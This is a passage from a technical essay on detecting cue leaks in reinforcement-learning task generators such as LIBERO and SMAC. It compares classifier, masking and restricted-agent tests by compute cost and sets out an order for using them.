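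In a similar test for robots, Lian and colleagues measured how well a policy's model predicts the instruction from the images. They used it to study the policy, and interpreted accurate predictions on LIBERO's Goal suite as overconfidence because one scene there fits ten instructions. A designer could use the same measurement to test the generator. If a predictor was right more than one time in ten on new episodes, the images would have to contain a clue to the instruction. Lian and colleagues also note that the instructions share a template, "put the [object] in/on the [receptacle]", so a model can predict many of the words without knowing the task. A classifier should therefore predict the task rather than the wording.

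Some generators are simple enough to check without a classifier. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* analyzed LIBERO by reading its task files. The best possible scores without the instruction can be calculated from those files. The policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions scored within 4 points of them on three of the four suites, and within 10 points on Spatial. A designer could have reached nearly the same answer by reading the files instead of training a policy.

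### What each substitute can show

The table compares the methods. The cost of the classifier is an estimate, and the others follow from published experiments.

| Method | Example of the cost | What a good score shows | What a poor score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on levels | Minutes per mask | The first observation contains a cue | Cues that appear later or that the classifier cannot learn |
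| Test-time masking | 2,000 episodes for LIBERO's four suites | A policy can succeed without the input | Whether the unfamiliar input disrupted the policy |
| Masked value regression | About 1 GPU-hour per map, seed and mask | Episodes are predictable without the input | Whether the agent needs the input to act well |
| Small restricted agent | 2 CPU-minutes to 11 CPU-hours per run | An agent can exploit a cue by acting | Cues that need a larger network or more experience |
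| Full restricted run | 11 to 14 GPU-hours per StarCraft run | The same, with the strongest learner available | Cues that training failed to find |

Test-time masking needs a trained agent but no further training. A single pass with a blank instruction takes 2,000 episodes at the usual 50 per task. Xie and Alanwar ran 21,350 episodes with swapped and degraded instructions, the equivalent of more than ten such passes.

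Masked value regression, which predicts a trained team's value estimates from the remaining features, also starts from agents with full input. With two masks (everything and nothing), three seeds and 15 types of battle, it would take about 90 GPU-hours, compared with at least 480 for the restricted agents. Its good scores are weaker evidence than good scores from the other methods in the table, because a network can predict how a battle will end without being able to win it.

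A small restricted agent is the closest substitute for the full test. For the open-loop mask, it can be as small as the oscillators that Raffin and colleagues used for walking robots. A million steps took 2 minutes with the oscillators on an ordinary processor, compared with 10 minutes for PPO and 80 for SAC, or 30 for SAC on a GPU. For games that need some vision, *MinAtar* (2019) provides miniature versions of five Atari games. Its agents trained on a processor for 5 million frames. On one game, each frame took about 8 milliseconds, so a run lasted about 11 hours, which was short enough for the researchers to use 30 seeds per setting.

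That is no faster than the 9 hours that Daley and Amato needed for 200 million full-size frames, though it needs no GPU. Efficient code can save as much time as a smaller task. A designer should also shrink the agent and leave the generator unchanged, because a miniature version of a game is a new generator and may lack the cue.

Stopping early is another way to reduce compute. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting Atari scores after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. Between 10 million and 200 million frames, their Sarsa agent, which had full input, improved from 28.7 to 31.8 on Freeway and from 2,088 to 4,395 on Asterix. If a restricted agent is clearly above chance at the first checkpoint, the designer can stop there and save 95% of the frames. If it is at chance, the designer has to continue or accept a weaker result.

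### An order of use

These methods all have the same asymmetry, in that a score above chance settles more than a score at chance. A designer can therefore start with the cheapest and pay for the next only when the last one has found nothing:

1. Read the generator's code or task files and count how many goals each scene can have. If most scenes have one goal and the task is supposed to require the instruction, change the generator before running anything.
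2. Run scripts that need no training, such as doing nothing, always moving in one direction, or replaying a successful episode. If one scores well, decide whether the task or the reward is at fault.
3. Train classifiers on sampled levels with as many masks as possible, and retest the hits on new levels. If a hit survives, find the cue, repair the generator and return to the first step.
4. If a trained agent already exists, blank out its inputs at test time. Treat a high score as a leak and ignore a low one. Add masked value regression where the rewarded choice is hard to label, as in StarCraft, and use its results to decide which maps to test next.
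5. Train a small restricted agent on the real generator and on a copy with a planted cue. If it beats chance on the real one, repair the generator. If it misses the planted cue, enlarge the agent or train it longer before drawing any conclusion.
6. Run the full restricted agent for the masks that still matter, usually those that hide an input the task is supposed to require.

After a repair, the designer should repeat the steps that need little compute, because deleting or rebalancing levels can create new cues. The full run can wait until the generator stops changing.

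In a small experiment where the intended agent trains in a few minutes, a designer can skip most of this and test the trained agent on levels from the control generator, as Langosco and colleagues did with the displaced coin. A drop in score shows that the agent relied on a cue, which is often all the designer needs to know.

### When the full run is worth its price

Let *C* be the compute used by the restricted run, *L* the training compute that a leak would waste, and *p* the probability that the run finds a leak missed by the steps that use less compute. On compute alone, the run is worth doing if *pL* > *C*. If there is a 20% chance that a leak remains and a 60% chance that the restricted agent would find it, then *p* is 12%, and the planned training has to use more than about eight times as much compute as the test.

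A single experiment rarely meets this condition, because the restricted run takes nearly as much compute as the main one. A long training run can easily meet it if a shorter restricted run is enough to expose the leak. For example, a designer who plans to train one agent for billions of steps could test each important mask with a few per cent as many steps.

The case for running the test is strongest before a generator is released, because a leak affects everyone who later uses it. Ellis and colleagues reported that agents could win many battles in the original StarCraft benchmark from the time step alone, and by then they counted more than 600 citations of the benchmark on Google Scholar. Testing it at release, with 14 maps and three seeds, would have taken 42 runs per algorithm. Ellis and colleagues also recommend evaluating on several benchmarks where possible, which limits the damage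 from a leak in any one of them.

A test before release should use more than one learning algorithm, which doubles the compute needed. Ellis and colleagues used only MAPPO for some of their SMACv2 experiments because it trains much faster than QMIX. Training time may also explain why they did not repeat the open-loop test with QMIX, the algorithm that had exposed the leak on 2c_vs_64zg. Running fewer masks could free compute for a second algorithm, since the classifiers may already have shown which masks need a full run.
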